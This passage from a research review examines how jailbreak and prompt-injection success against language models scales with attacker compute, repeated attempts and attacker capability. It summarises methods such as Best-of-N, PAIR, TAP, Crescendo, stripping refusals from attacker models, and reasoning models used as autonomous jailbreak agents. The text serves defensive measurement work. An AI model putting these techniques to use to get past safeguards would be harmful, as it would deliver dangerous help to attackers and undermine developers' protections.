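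FLOPs also leave out work that somebody else has already done. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that an attacker who copies a jailbreak from a public list would count as spending zero FLOPs. It argues that developers are likely to block published jailbreaks in newer models, so these attacks do not stay useful for long. That is plausible for a hosted service, but not for a model that people have already downloaded.

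### Spending compute on the answer

Defenders can also use compute when the model answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and a developer can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this helps against attacks. They used the company's models o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks in the study.

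In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked stretch of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. One attack filled the stretch with many examples of the wrong behavior. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number, its success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. The researchers saw the same pattern when they planted instructions in a web page the model was reading to answer a question. Extra reasoning helped in nearly all tasks even when the attacker could set some of the model's internal inputs directly, although a sufficiently strong version of this attack still worked.

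Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. Attacks developed against other levels worked 36 percent of the time against the lowest level and 19 percent against the highest. The extra reasoning helped the defender, but it only about doubled the number of attempts skilled people needed.

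The exceptions concern the requests that developers worry about most. When an attacking language model could rephrase a harmful request in any way that might still obtain relevant information, it succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how long the target model reasoned. But more reasoning almost steadily improved the target's results on a fixed set of 35 published jailbreaks, so that test alone would have suggested that the defense also worked for harmful requests.

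Zaremba and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to ambiguity. The attacker usually removed the obvious bad intent, and the answer to the reworded question might no longer break any rule. The researchers compare the model to a judge and its safety rules to the law. More time to think helps a judge apply a clear law, but it does not fill gaps in the law. This explanation is not very reassuring if the rules leave such gaps in a dangerous field, because an attacker can still get useful information by asking an innocent-looking question.

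In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests on twelve non-OpenAI, open-weight reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They cut the reasoning off at a set length, or added the word "Wait" to make it continue. With 16,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 100, QwQ-32B resisted about 75 percent of prompt injections, up from 35 percent. It also protected a secret in its instructions about 80 percent of the time, up from 60 percent. For harmful requests, longer reasoning again made little difference.

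All these figures apply only if the attacker sees just the final answer. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning text itself, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. One model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent. That drop matters less than it seems, because an injection attacker usually cares about what the model finally does. But a leaked secret or a set of harmful instructions is just as useful to an attacker if it appears in the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning helps, but in a public competition, people extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Longer reasoning can also make models less safe when they operate other programs while reasoning. In a simulation of such tool use, one model's resistance to unsafe actions fell from 100 to about 87 percent.

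To explain these mixed results, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra reasoning helps only if the model can still follow instructions when the input is under attack, and that training on similar attacks gives it this ability. They tested this on models that read images. In one experiment, they added an instruction that contradicted the attacker's goal and repeated it up to five times, while an attacker with full access altered the image. For a model without adversarial training, the attacker needed an average of 6.2 steps with no instruction and 7.4 with five repetitions. For the most heavily trained model, the average rose from 25.4 to 63.2.

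If this explanation is right, more compute at answering time strengthens a defense that already works but cannot replace one. Most of the models in these experiments were small, and the best evidence is for images, where researchers can limit how much an attack changes the input, which they cannot do with text. Longer reasoning also costs the developer money on every legitimate question, unless the developer can tell in advance which inputs need it.

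### Image classifiers and Go programs

Two older contests between attackers and defenders show what happens when defenders use a great deal of computing power. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. They trained many classifiers, varying the number of parameters and the number and quality of artificial training pictures, and fitted a formula to the results. In the formula, errors shrink as the model and the data grow, but level off above zero.

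Their best classifier labeled 74 percent of attacked pictures correctly, 3 points more than the previous record, after training that took over 10^21 FLOPs. The formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90 percent, about what people achieve on the same pictures. Closing that 16-point gap with these methods would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs, close to a billion times the compute used for their record. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

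Part of the ceiling comes from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of the attacked pictures no longer match their original labels, so a classifier that saw exactly what people see would still be marked wrong on them. OpenAI's reworded misuse requests have a similar problem, because the rewording may have made them acceptable to answer. In both cases, some failures that look impossible to remove may not be failures of the defense. The gap between 74 and 90 percent is real, though, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that closing it will take better methods, because simply adding compute is impractical.

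*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that regularly beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, even though the board game Go should suit defenders better. Go programs play far above human level, an attacker can make only legal moves, and becoming harder to beat does not conflict with playing well. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring. A human expert learned to do the same without a computer's help. The attack could succeed even when KataGo used ten million steps of search per move, which is the Go counterpart of letting a language model reason for longer.

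In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to fix the weakness. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to the program's training, and the resulting version never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further, using 8 percent as much compute as the defense had used, and its win rate rose to 92 percent. It won with a slight variation on the old strategy.

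The second defense alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The final program lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained on. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the program's training compute and without access to the intermediate versions, won 81 percent of games when the program searched 512 steps per move. Another attacker, trained with 26 percent of the program's compute, still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 steps, about a thousand times the search needed for superhuman play. The third defense used a different type of neural network, and the ring attack worked on that too.

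More search reduced the losses, and some attacks quickly became less effective as the program searched further. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that training narrowed the range of attacks that work. But a developer who tested the final program only against the nine rounds of earlier attackers would have thought the problem almost solved. Each round had taught the program to handle particular versions of the ring, but it did not generalize to others that amateur players easily defend against.

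### From small models to deployed ones

Howe and colleagues tested no model above 14 billion parameters, and most of their evidence comes from tasks with two possible answers. On the two tasks about helpful and harmless conversations, every model labeled less than 75 percent of the texts correctly before any attack. These models are poor stand-ins for a large commercial model deciding whether to help with a complicated request, but better ones for the classifiers that developers place in front of such models, which are usually fairly small and also choose between two answers. The limited results on harmful requests broadly resembled those on the other tasks.

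Some of the differences suggest that real defenders will do better than the slopes imply. The study covered one defense, adversarial training with an attack that takes a lot of compute. Howe and colleagues note that training attacks can be generated with less compute, which could give defenders more robustness for the same compute, and that companies probably combine several safeguards. An outside attacker also cannot run GCG directly on a model whose parameters are secret. Too many suspicious requests may get the attacker's account closed, so the attacker may run out of attempts long before running out of compute.

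Other differences favor attackers. None of the attacks in *Risk Under Pressure* adapted to a particular defense, and the researchers stopped each one after ten steps. A person who understands a safeguard may need very little compute to defeat it, so FLOPs mostly measure how far a given method gets when nobody improves it. On the 7-billion-parameter model that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, switching from GCG to ready-made templates cut the compute needed by a factor of about 17. An attacker who switched would gain that much without new hardware, and a forecast based on GCG's curve would have missed it.

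## Repeated attempts and failures too rare to appear in a test

An attacker who cannot improve an attack can still repeat it. The third premise behind trusting a passed test is that later attackers will not try more often than the testers did. The number of attempts is easy to confuse with the quality of each one, because a better attacker needs fewer attempts. To separate the two, researchers keep the attack method fixed and measure how success grows with the number of attempts.

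### One request, many attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same forbidden request can fail 999 times and then succeed. ASR@N is the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

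ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,000 attempts the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 success is almost certain.

The same formula gives the most a tester can conclude from a run with no successes. If n independent attempts all fail, the tester can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, every value of p that would have made such a run less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 failed attempts, p could therefore still be as high as about 0.3 percent, which would mean about 30 successes in the next 10,000 attempts. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million attempts without a success.

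VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. If those attempts were independent, the chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 1.5 percent, and at that rate another 200 attempts would very probably include a success.

### Why hard requests change the curve

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test in which strong prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7 percent of the time on a single attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 percent chance, the last two figures would be 38 and 99 percent. The most likely reason for the gap is that targets differ in difficulty, so the easy ones are compromised early and most later attempts are made against the hard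 ones.

The table shows how much this matters, using three invented sets of requests. In each set, 10 percent of requests get past the safeguards on the first attempt. The figures are the shares of requests that have not yet gotten past them.

| Attempts per request | All requests have p = 10% | p varies smoothly (Beta distribution) | Half have p = 20%, half are unbreakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
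| 10 | 35% | 47% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 8% | 50% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 0.9% | 50% |

The middle column uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with a shape that depends on two numbers, α and β (here 1 and 9). Averaging (1 − p)^N over such a distribution gives, for large N,

share still unbroken ≈ C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. This is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by the same factor. The more requests have a p close to zero, the smaller α is and the more slowly the share falls.

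Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using jailbreak data for 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that all attempts fail shrank exponentially as the number of attempts grew. For most models, the average of these chances across requests followed a power law, because a few very hard requests dominated it once the chances for the others were close to zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its average fell faster than a power law because every request succeeded within the attempts available, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the decline.

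### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested repetition as an attack. The researchers' program makes random surface changes to a request, such as odd capitalization, and sends new versions until one works. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single plain request succeeded 0.6 percent of the time, while the program succeeded on 41 percent of requests within 100 attempts and 78 percent within 10,000. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request cost $9 in total and succeeded on half of the requests. When the researchers resent a version that had worked, it worked again only about 20 percent of the time, so luck accounted for much of the success.

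Hughes and colleagues also fitted a power law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the success rate for up to 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across text, image and audio attacks. They checked every apparent success by hand, which matters more as the number of attempts grows. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand would count 63 percent of unbreakable requests as broken after a thousand attempts at each.

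Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made such forecasts from far fewer attempts with a method they call SABER. They used 159 requests, three automated attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges, which gives twelve combinations. For each, they ran 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curve, then gave SABER only 100 of them. SABER fits a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each request and extends the curve from the last measured point:

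unbroken share at N = unbroken share at n × (n/N)^α.

If 20 percent of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, SABER forecasts that 8 percent will remain unbroken after 1,000. On average, its forecast of ASR@1000, the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts, was off by 1.66 percentage points. The naive method, which inserts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points. It assigns a p of zero to any request with no successes in 100 attempts, and so predicts that the request will never be broken. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6 percent, compared with forecasts of 89.4 percent from SABER and 77.2 percent from the naive method.

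The fitted values of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 among the combinations that the Beta distribution described well. Making ten times as many attempts leaves about 71 percent of the unbroken requests unbroken when α is 0.15, but less than 4 percent when it is 1.44. Ranking attacks by their success on the first attempt can therefore be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes succeeded less often at first than a model trained to write adversarial strings, but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt. Feng and colleagues' simulations suggest that a tester with a fixed budget does better to try many requests about ten times each than a few requests hundreds of times each.

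The Beta distribution passed Feng and colleagues' statistical checks in nine of the twelve combinations. It also implies that every request eventually succeeds if it is repeated enough times. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which some requests never succeed, so ASR@N levels off below 100 percent, but 100 attempts can hardly distinguish a request with a p of zero from one with a p of one in 10,000. SABER's remaining errors were more often underestimates of ASR@N than overestimates, which is dangerous for a developer because underestimates make safeguards look stronger than they are.

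### Does the power law hold?

At Harvard's Kempner Institute, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the curve can change form when the attacker adds an optimized string to the request. With k attempts, they give the unbroken share as

C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk),

where ν plays the part of α. The value of μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law remains. If the string gives even the safest request some minimum chance of a harmful answer, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually takes over. With a minimum chance of 1 percent, that factor alone shrinks the unbroken share more than 20,000-fold over 1,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues saw this polynomial-to-exponential crossover in the small model Llama 3.2 3B, whereas a much stronger OpenAI model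 stayed close to a power law under attack.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and the crossover. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one, and once attacks on the others have succeeded, the curve follows that request's own exponential. When Biroli drew random subsets of a 400-request list, the switch to an exponential came later for larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. Before the switch, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, rather than staying constant as a power law requires.

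Biroli replaced the Beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely hard requests, fitted it to 100 random variations of each request with 300 responses per variation, and used it to predict results for 10,000 variations with one response each. On two open-weight models, its predictions of the share of requests left unbroken were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method. It also predicted better than the Beta method under a stricter judge. This check mattered because people agreed with only 14 percent of the first judge's verdicts that a response was harmful.

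A rising exponent would explain why SABER's estimates tend to be too low, since a curve fitted to early attempts would miss the later acceleration. But Biroli's experiments covered only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and used random changes instead of optimized strings, so the crossover may still occur with the attacks that Halder and colleagues studied. The disagreement matters little to an attacker with a single goal, whose chances depend on p for one request and follow the simple formula.

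### Learning from near misses

The rule of three treats every failed attempt alike, although some come much closer to success than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic researchers, uses this difference. For each query in a test, it estimates an elicitation probability, the share of responses that would show the unwanted behavior if someone sent that query over and over. A query that fails once may have a probability of one in a hundred or one in a billion. The highest probabilities in the sample indicate what a larger sample would contain.

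Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, suggests that the top scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Most of their tests used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In the misuse tests, which concerned dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. Over all test sizes, forecasts for the most effective query came within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time and were too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that extrapolated from average queries was too low 72 percent of the time.

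A tenfold error is large for a developer who has promised a particular failure rate, but an estimate with that error is much more informative than a count of zero failures. The method can also reveal risk that builds up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86 percent.

Estimating the probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's numerical scores. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a sampling method that could give the forecast more precise inputs. With either method, the forecast assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues studied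 attackers who do not adapt, and note that real attackers may.

### What breaks the extrapolation

All these forecasts need attempts that differ from one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that one of their own experiments did not meet this condition. They had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with its randomness switched off, so the 100 attempts were in effect one. The same mistake would make 1,000 attempts without a failure look far more reassuring than they are. Zhang and colleagues recommend counting the distinct responses, while allowing for filters that return the same refusal every time.

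Attackers who learn from their failures, as the attacking models in *Adaptive Adversaries* did, break the assumption of independence in the other direction. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), attackers choosing among known but mostly weak jailbreaks reached about 50 percent success when they used earlier results to pick the next one, compared with about 20 percent when they chose at random. A curve fitted to random attempts would underestimate how often such attackers succeed.

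The forecast can be badly wrong if the attacker changes method. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with a second known technique, the number of attempts needed to succeed on 74 percent of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. Zhang and colleagues tested a defense that tells the model to judge each request before answering it. On Llama 3.1 8B, 100 attempts with random surface changes got past the defense on 3 percent of requests, while 100 attempts that presented the request in a different form got past it on 67 percent. Only about a third of those successes gave specific, usable help, but the 3 percent result would have given a tester no reason to expect so many.

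The share of single attempts that a defense blocks also does not predict how well it will withstand repeated attempts. On another model, Gemma 2 9B, the same defense stopped 99.8 percent of individual attempts and a separate classifier stopped 95.6 percent. Yet after 100 attempts per request, attackers had succeeded on 12 of 100 requests against the first defense and 10 against the second. The self-judging model makes its safety decision partly at random, so every attempt gives the attacker another chance. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to screen requests in a separate step that always gives the same verdict on the same input, though they did not measure how much delay this adds or how often it wrongly blocks users.

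Defenders can also stop repeated attempts by closing accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 0.1 percent, and that the provider detects 5 percent of failed attempts and closes the account each time. The attacker has about a 2 percent chance of succeeding before losing an account, and needs about 50 accounts on average for one success. The cost of a new account may matter more to this attacker than the cost of an attempt. A daily limit on attempts is a weaker defense because it delays a patient attacker without reducing the total number of attempts they can make.

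### Whose attempts to count

In one public competition, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) counted more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants against 13 models, or roughly 600 attempts per participant and 19,000 per model. If attackers share what they find, or if a single success would be disastrous, the developer should use the larger figure. If attackers work alone and each success does limited damage, the smaller figure is better for estimating a typical attacker's chances, and the total harm depends on how many attackers there are. The larger figure overstates the number of independent attempts when many people try the same well-known trick.

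Prompt injection makes attempts harder to count, because an attacker can plant a text once and thousands of assistants may read it. Each reading is an attempt, but no account shows a suspicious series of failures. When CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, repeated its prompt injection attacks on AI agents, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent, according to Weights & Biases.

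The developer's own usage figures correctly count the opportunities for failures that nobody is trying to cause, such as a model taking a harmful action during ordinary work. Ordinary users do not adapt their requests to defeat a safeguard, so a small trial can represent later use reasonably well until the users or their tasks change. With attackers, the developer can count only the attempts that reach its servers. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can make as many attempts as their computing budget allows, and no provider sees them.

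## Attackers more capable than the model they attack

More computing power and more attempts let an attacker get further with a given method, while skill determines how good each attempt is. The fourth premise behind trusting a passed test is that later attackers will be no more skilled than the testers were. Progress in AI threatens this premise because attackers can have a language model write their attacks. Researchers study the problem using the capability gap, which is the attacking model's general ability minus that of the model it attacks.

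### Six hundred pairs of attacker and target

The main evidence comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025). The study covered more than 600 attacker-target pairs, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. The attackers were open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The targets also included closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

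A model with safety training usually refuses to help attack another model, so the researchers first removed the attackers' refusals, in most cases by training them briefly on about 1,500 harmful examples. Some attackers then answered the harmful requests themselves instead of trying to get the target to answer, and the researchers corrected this with about 1,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following. The whole procedure changed the attackers' scores on a test of general ability by at most 4 percentage points.

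The attackers used four published methods, including PAIR, the rewriting attack from the compute comparison above. TAP develops several prompts at once and drops the weak ones. PAP rewrites the request using different persuasion strategies and does not adjust to the replies. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and approaches the forbidden one over several turns. Each method had 24 or 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a separate model judged the answers. The ASR here is the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked. For each pair of attacker and target, Panfilov and colleagues kept the result of the most successful method.

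They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. The strongest attacker scored about 62 percent. For most targets, success declined gradually as the target's score approached that level and fell rapidly above it.

To describe this more exactly, the researchers converted the exam scores to logits (log-odds), as in the earlier formula for attack compute, and defined the gap as their difference:

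gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

Simple subtraction would treat a rise from 20 to 30 percent as equal to a rise from 89 to 99 percent, although the second removes nearly all the remaining errors. For each target, they then fitted a line:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b.

The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back into percentages. The slope k determines how quickly the success rate rises with the gap, and b determines how often an attacker succeeds when it is exactly as capable as the target.

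### One target and four attackers

For example, Llama 3.1 8B scores 41 percent on MMLU-Pro and has a fitted k of 1.45 and b of −0.43. An attacker that scores 25 percent has a gap of −0.73, so logit(ASR) is 1.45 × (−0.73) − 0.43, or about −1.49, which corresponds to an ASR of 18 percent. The table gives the line's predictions, not measured results, for this attacker and three others.

| Attacker | Parameters | MMLU-Pro score | Gap | Predicted ASR |
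|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 13 billion | 25% | −0.73 | 18% |
| Hypothetical equal | – | 41% | 0 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 52% | 0.44 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 62% | 0.85 | 69% |

Vicuna-13B and Qwen2.5-14B are almost the same size, so they use about the same computing power per word, and both had the same number of attempts. The difference between their success rates, 18 and 55 percent, therefore comes from skill. Each one-unit increase in the capability gap between attacker and target multiplies the odds of success against this target by about 4.3.

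The line accounts for 77 percent of the variation in the results for Llama 3.1 8B, measured on the logit scale. That figure ranges from 41 to 81 percent across the 27 targets with published fits, and is only 44 to 55 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and o4-mini. Every attacker was less capable than these four models, so their results cover only part of the curve, and any prediction about an equal or stronger attacker is an extrapolation. The lines also include one artificial point per target, because the researchers treated an undisguised request as the work of an attacker who scores no better than random guessing.

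When attackers used PAIR on a second set of requests, which unambiguously asked for help with catastrophic harm, their success still rose with their ability. They were more successful on this set than on the first.

### Frozen safeguards and human testers

The target model is the same throughout the table. Someone who tested it with Vicuna-13B would have expected attackers to succeed on about one request in five, but its safeguards would fail on more than half the requests once people could download Qwen2.5-14B. A safeguard that nobody updates therefore protects less as attackers' models improve. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open-weight model.

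The curve also implies that an attacker of fixed ability will succeed less often as new targets overtake it. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that this will happen to people once models surpass them in general ability. If a human team then finds no flaws, the model might be robust, or the team might be too weak to find flaws that an AI attacker as capable as the model would find.

The direction of this forecast seems plausible, but its timing is very uncertain. The forecast treats a human tester as an attacker who scores 89.8 percent on MMLU-Pro. In the experiments, attackers never succeeded on more than 20 percent of requests when the gap was below −3.5. A target that far ahead of the tester would have to score about 99.7 percent, and at that level a few faulty exam questions could affect the score more than any real difference in ability. Human testers also learn from one target to the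 next and can use AI tools, so their skill can improve.

In the 2025 competition described earlier, human attackers as a group did better than automated search, but newer evidence favors automated attackers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI built to find prompt injections. On scenarios from a public challenge held in late 2025, GPT-5.5 with a single attack per scenario roughly matched the human participants, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either.

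### Whether an exam score measures skill at attacking

MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, whereas the four attack methods rely heavily on persuasion and deceit. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated more strongly with scores in the social sciences, in which they include psychology, health and philosophy, than with scores in science and engineering. They suggest that good attackers may need some psychological insight. But more capable models score higher on nearly everything, so this is weak evidence about the cause, and multiple-choice questions about psychology don't measure whether a model can deceive anyone.

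Developers can train a model to attack, which is a greater difficulty. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning consistently made the small model Qwen3-8B a better attacker. The trained versions also did better on kinds of goals not included in their training. According to the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), specially trained attackers with only one billion parameters have jailbroken much larger models.

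GPT-Red takes this approach much further. Wallace and colleagues trained it against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time, so it had to keep finding new attacks as they improved. Training used about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. With the same number of test queries to the target, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5, so its advantage does not come only from making more attempts. During training it sometimes had access to the target's full sequence of actions and numerical scores, which outside attackers usually lack.

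Panfilov and colleagues anticipated that their framework might miss a weak model trained into a strong attacker, but noted that the specialized attackers of the time often did poorly against newer targets. GPT-Red makes that less reassuring, since it also worked on models and in settings absent from its training. An attacker's exam score is therefore better treated as a rough guide to what a model can do without attack training than as a limit on its attacking skill. Defenders also benefit from this training, as OpenAI used GPT-Red to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection.

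### Reasoning models as attackers

An attacker's ordinary reasoning ability can also matter a great deal. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) gave four reasoning models a single set of instructions and let each hold conversations of up to ten turns with nine targets. The attackers planned privately before each message. They had no special training, and nobody helped them during the conversations.

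The paper reports an overall success rate of 97.14 percent, meaning that 68 of 70 harmful requests reached the highest harm score with at least one combination of attacker and target. This is not the share of individual conversations that succeeded. For each target separately, the share of requests that reached the highest score with at least one attacker was 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3, 61 percent for GPT-4o, 33 percent for Llama 3.1 70B and 3 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet.

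Two control experiments help explain the result. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, even the most compliant target gave the most harmful kind of answer to only about 4 percent of them. When they replaced the attacker with DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before replying, only 4 of 900 replies received the highest harm score. The attacker's private planning therefore seems to have been important, though the second experiment used a small random sample of the requests and only one non-reasoning attacker.

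General ability was still not enough. Qwen3 235B, a large reasoning model, succeeded on only 13 percent of requests across all targets, compared with 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Unlike Panfilov and colleagues, Hagendorff and colleagues did not remove their attackers' safety training, so it may partly explain Qwen3's poor result.

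The study supports the concern about frozen safeguards but does not test the curve itself. Hagendorff and colleagues use the term "alignment regression" for the danger that better reasoning in new models can undermine the safety of older ones. They also tested a simple defense by adding a fixed reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse if the conversation had asked for anything harmful or moved toward it. With this defense, only 5 of 900 messages from DeepSeek-R1 produced the most harmful kind of answer. However, the attacker had no chance to adapt to the reminder, and the researchers did not measure how many innocent requests it would block.

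### Well-defended targets and the models of 2026

Four of the 29 targets in the study by Panfilov and colleagues, the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, were much harder to break than their exam scores suggested. According to the fitted lines, an attacker as capable as its target would succeed on less than 2 percent of requests against Llama 2 7B but about 95 percent against Qwen2.5 32B. Safety training can therefore outweigh a large difference in ability. Llama 2 is also known for refusing innocent requests, so some of its protection made it less useful. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

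Even this protection depended on the kind of attack. Llama 2 resisted persuasion by other models, but Andriushchenko and colleagues broke it on every request by searching for a prompt ending that worked. In the study by Panfilov and colleagues, better methods also let attackers succeed against models further ahead of them in capability. Like the compute curves, this curve can therefore underestimate how often an attacker with a new method will succeed.

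*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. The attackers were open-weight Qwen models with 27 or 32 billion parameters and no working refusals. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models judged the answer harmful. The table shows the share of requests on which each method succeeded. The last column counts only TAP attacks that got a response from the target.

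| Target | TAP | PAP | Both methods combined | TAP, answered attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 12.1% |

These low rates are expected when fairly small models attack much more capable ones. But robustness did not improve steadily with each new model. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the easiest to break overall, mainly because PAP's one-step persuasion worked on it far more often than on Fable 5. Much of Fable 5's advantage under TAP came from returning no answer to 44 percent of the attempts across both methods. Opus 4.8 was the most vulnerable of the three on cybersecurity, and Fable 5.1 was the most vulnerable on requests involving psychological manipulation.

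Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two targets, so a stronger attacker could explain part of Fable 5.1's worse result. Because each target faced only one attacking model, the results show how often weaker attackers succeed but not how quickly success would rise as attackers improve. Measuring that would require attacking the same target with several models of different ability, as Panfilov and colleagues did. Both studies left out the separate classifiers and monitoring that protect many commercial services.

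### How soon strong attackers become common

A short round of training removes an open-weight model's refusals, and no provider can cut off the person using it. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed models is therefore a rough estimate of how long a developer has before many people can use an equally capable model for attacks.

In cybersecurity, this delay is 4 to 7 months, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The delay was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

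These figures measure skill at attacking computers, not at jailbreaking models. An earlier AISI report used outside data to estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months in general performance. If jailbreaking ability lags by about as much, a developer who tests a safeguard against the best closed model available has perhaps half a year before equally able attackers become freely available. That period could be shorter if someone trains an open-weight model specifically to attack. It could also be longer, since AISI warns that its result does not predict when open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber ability it saw in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

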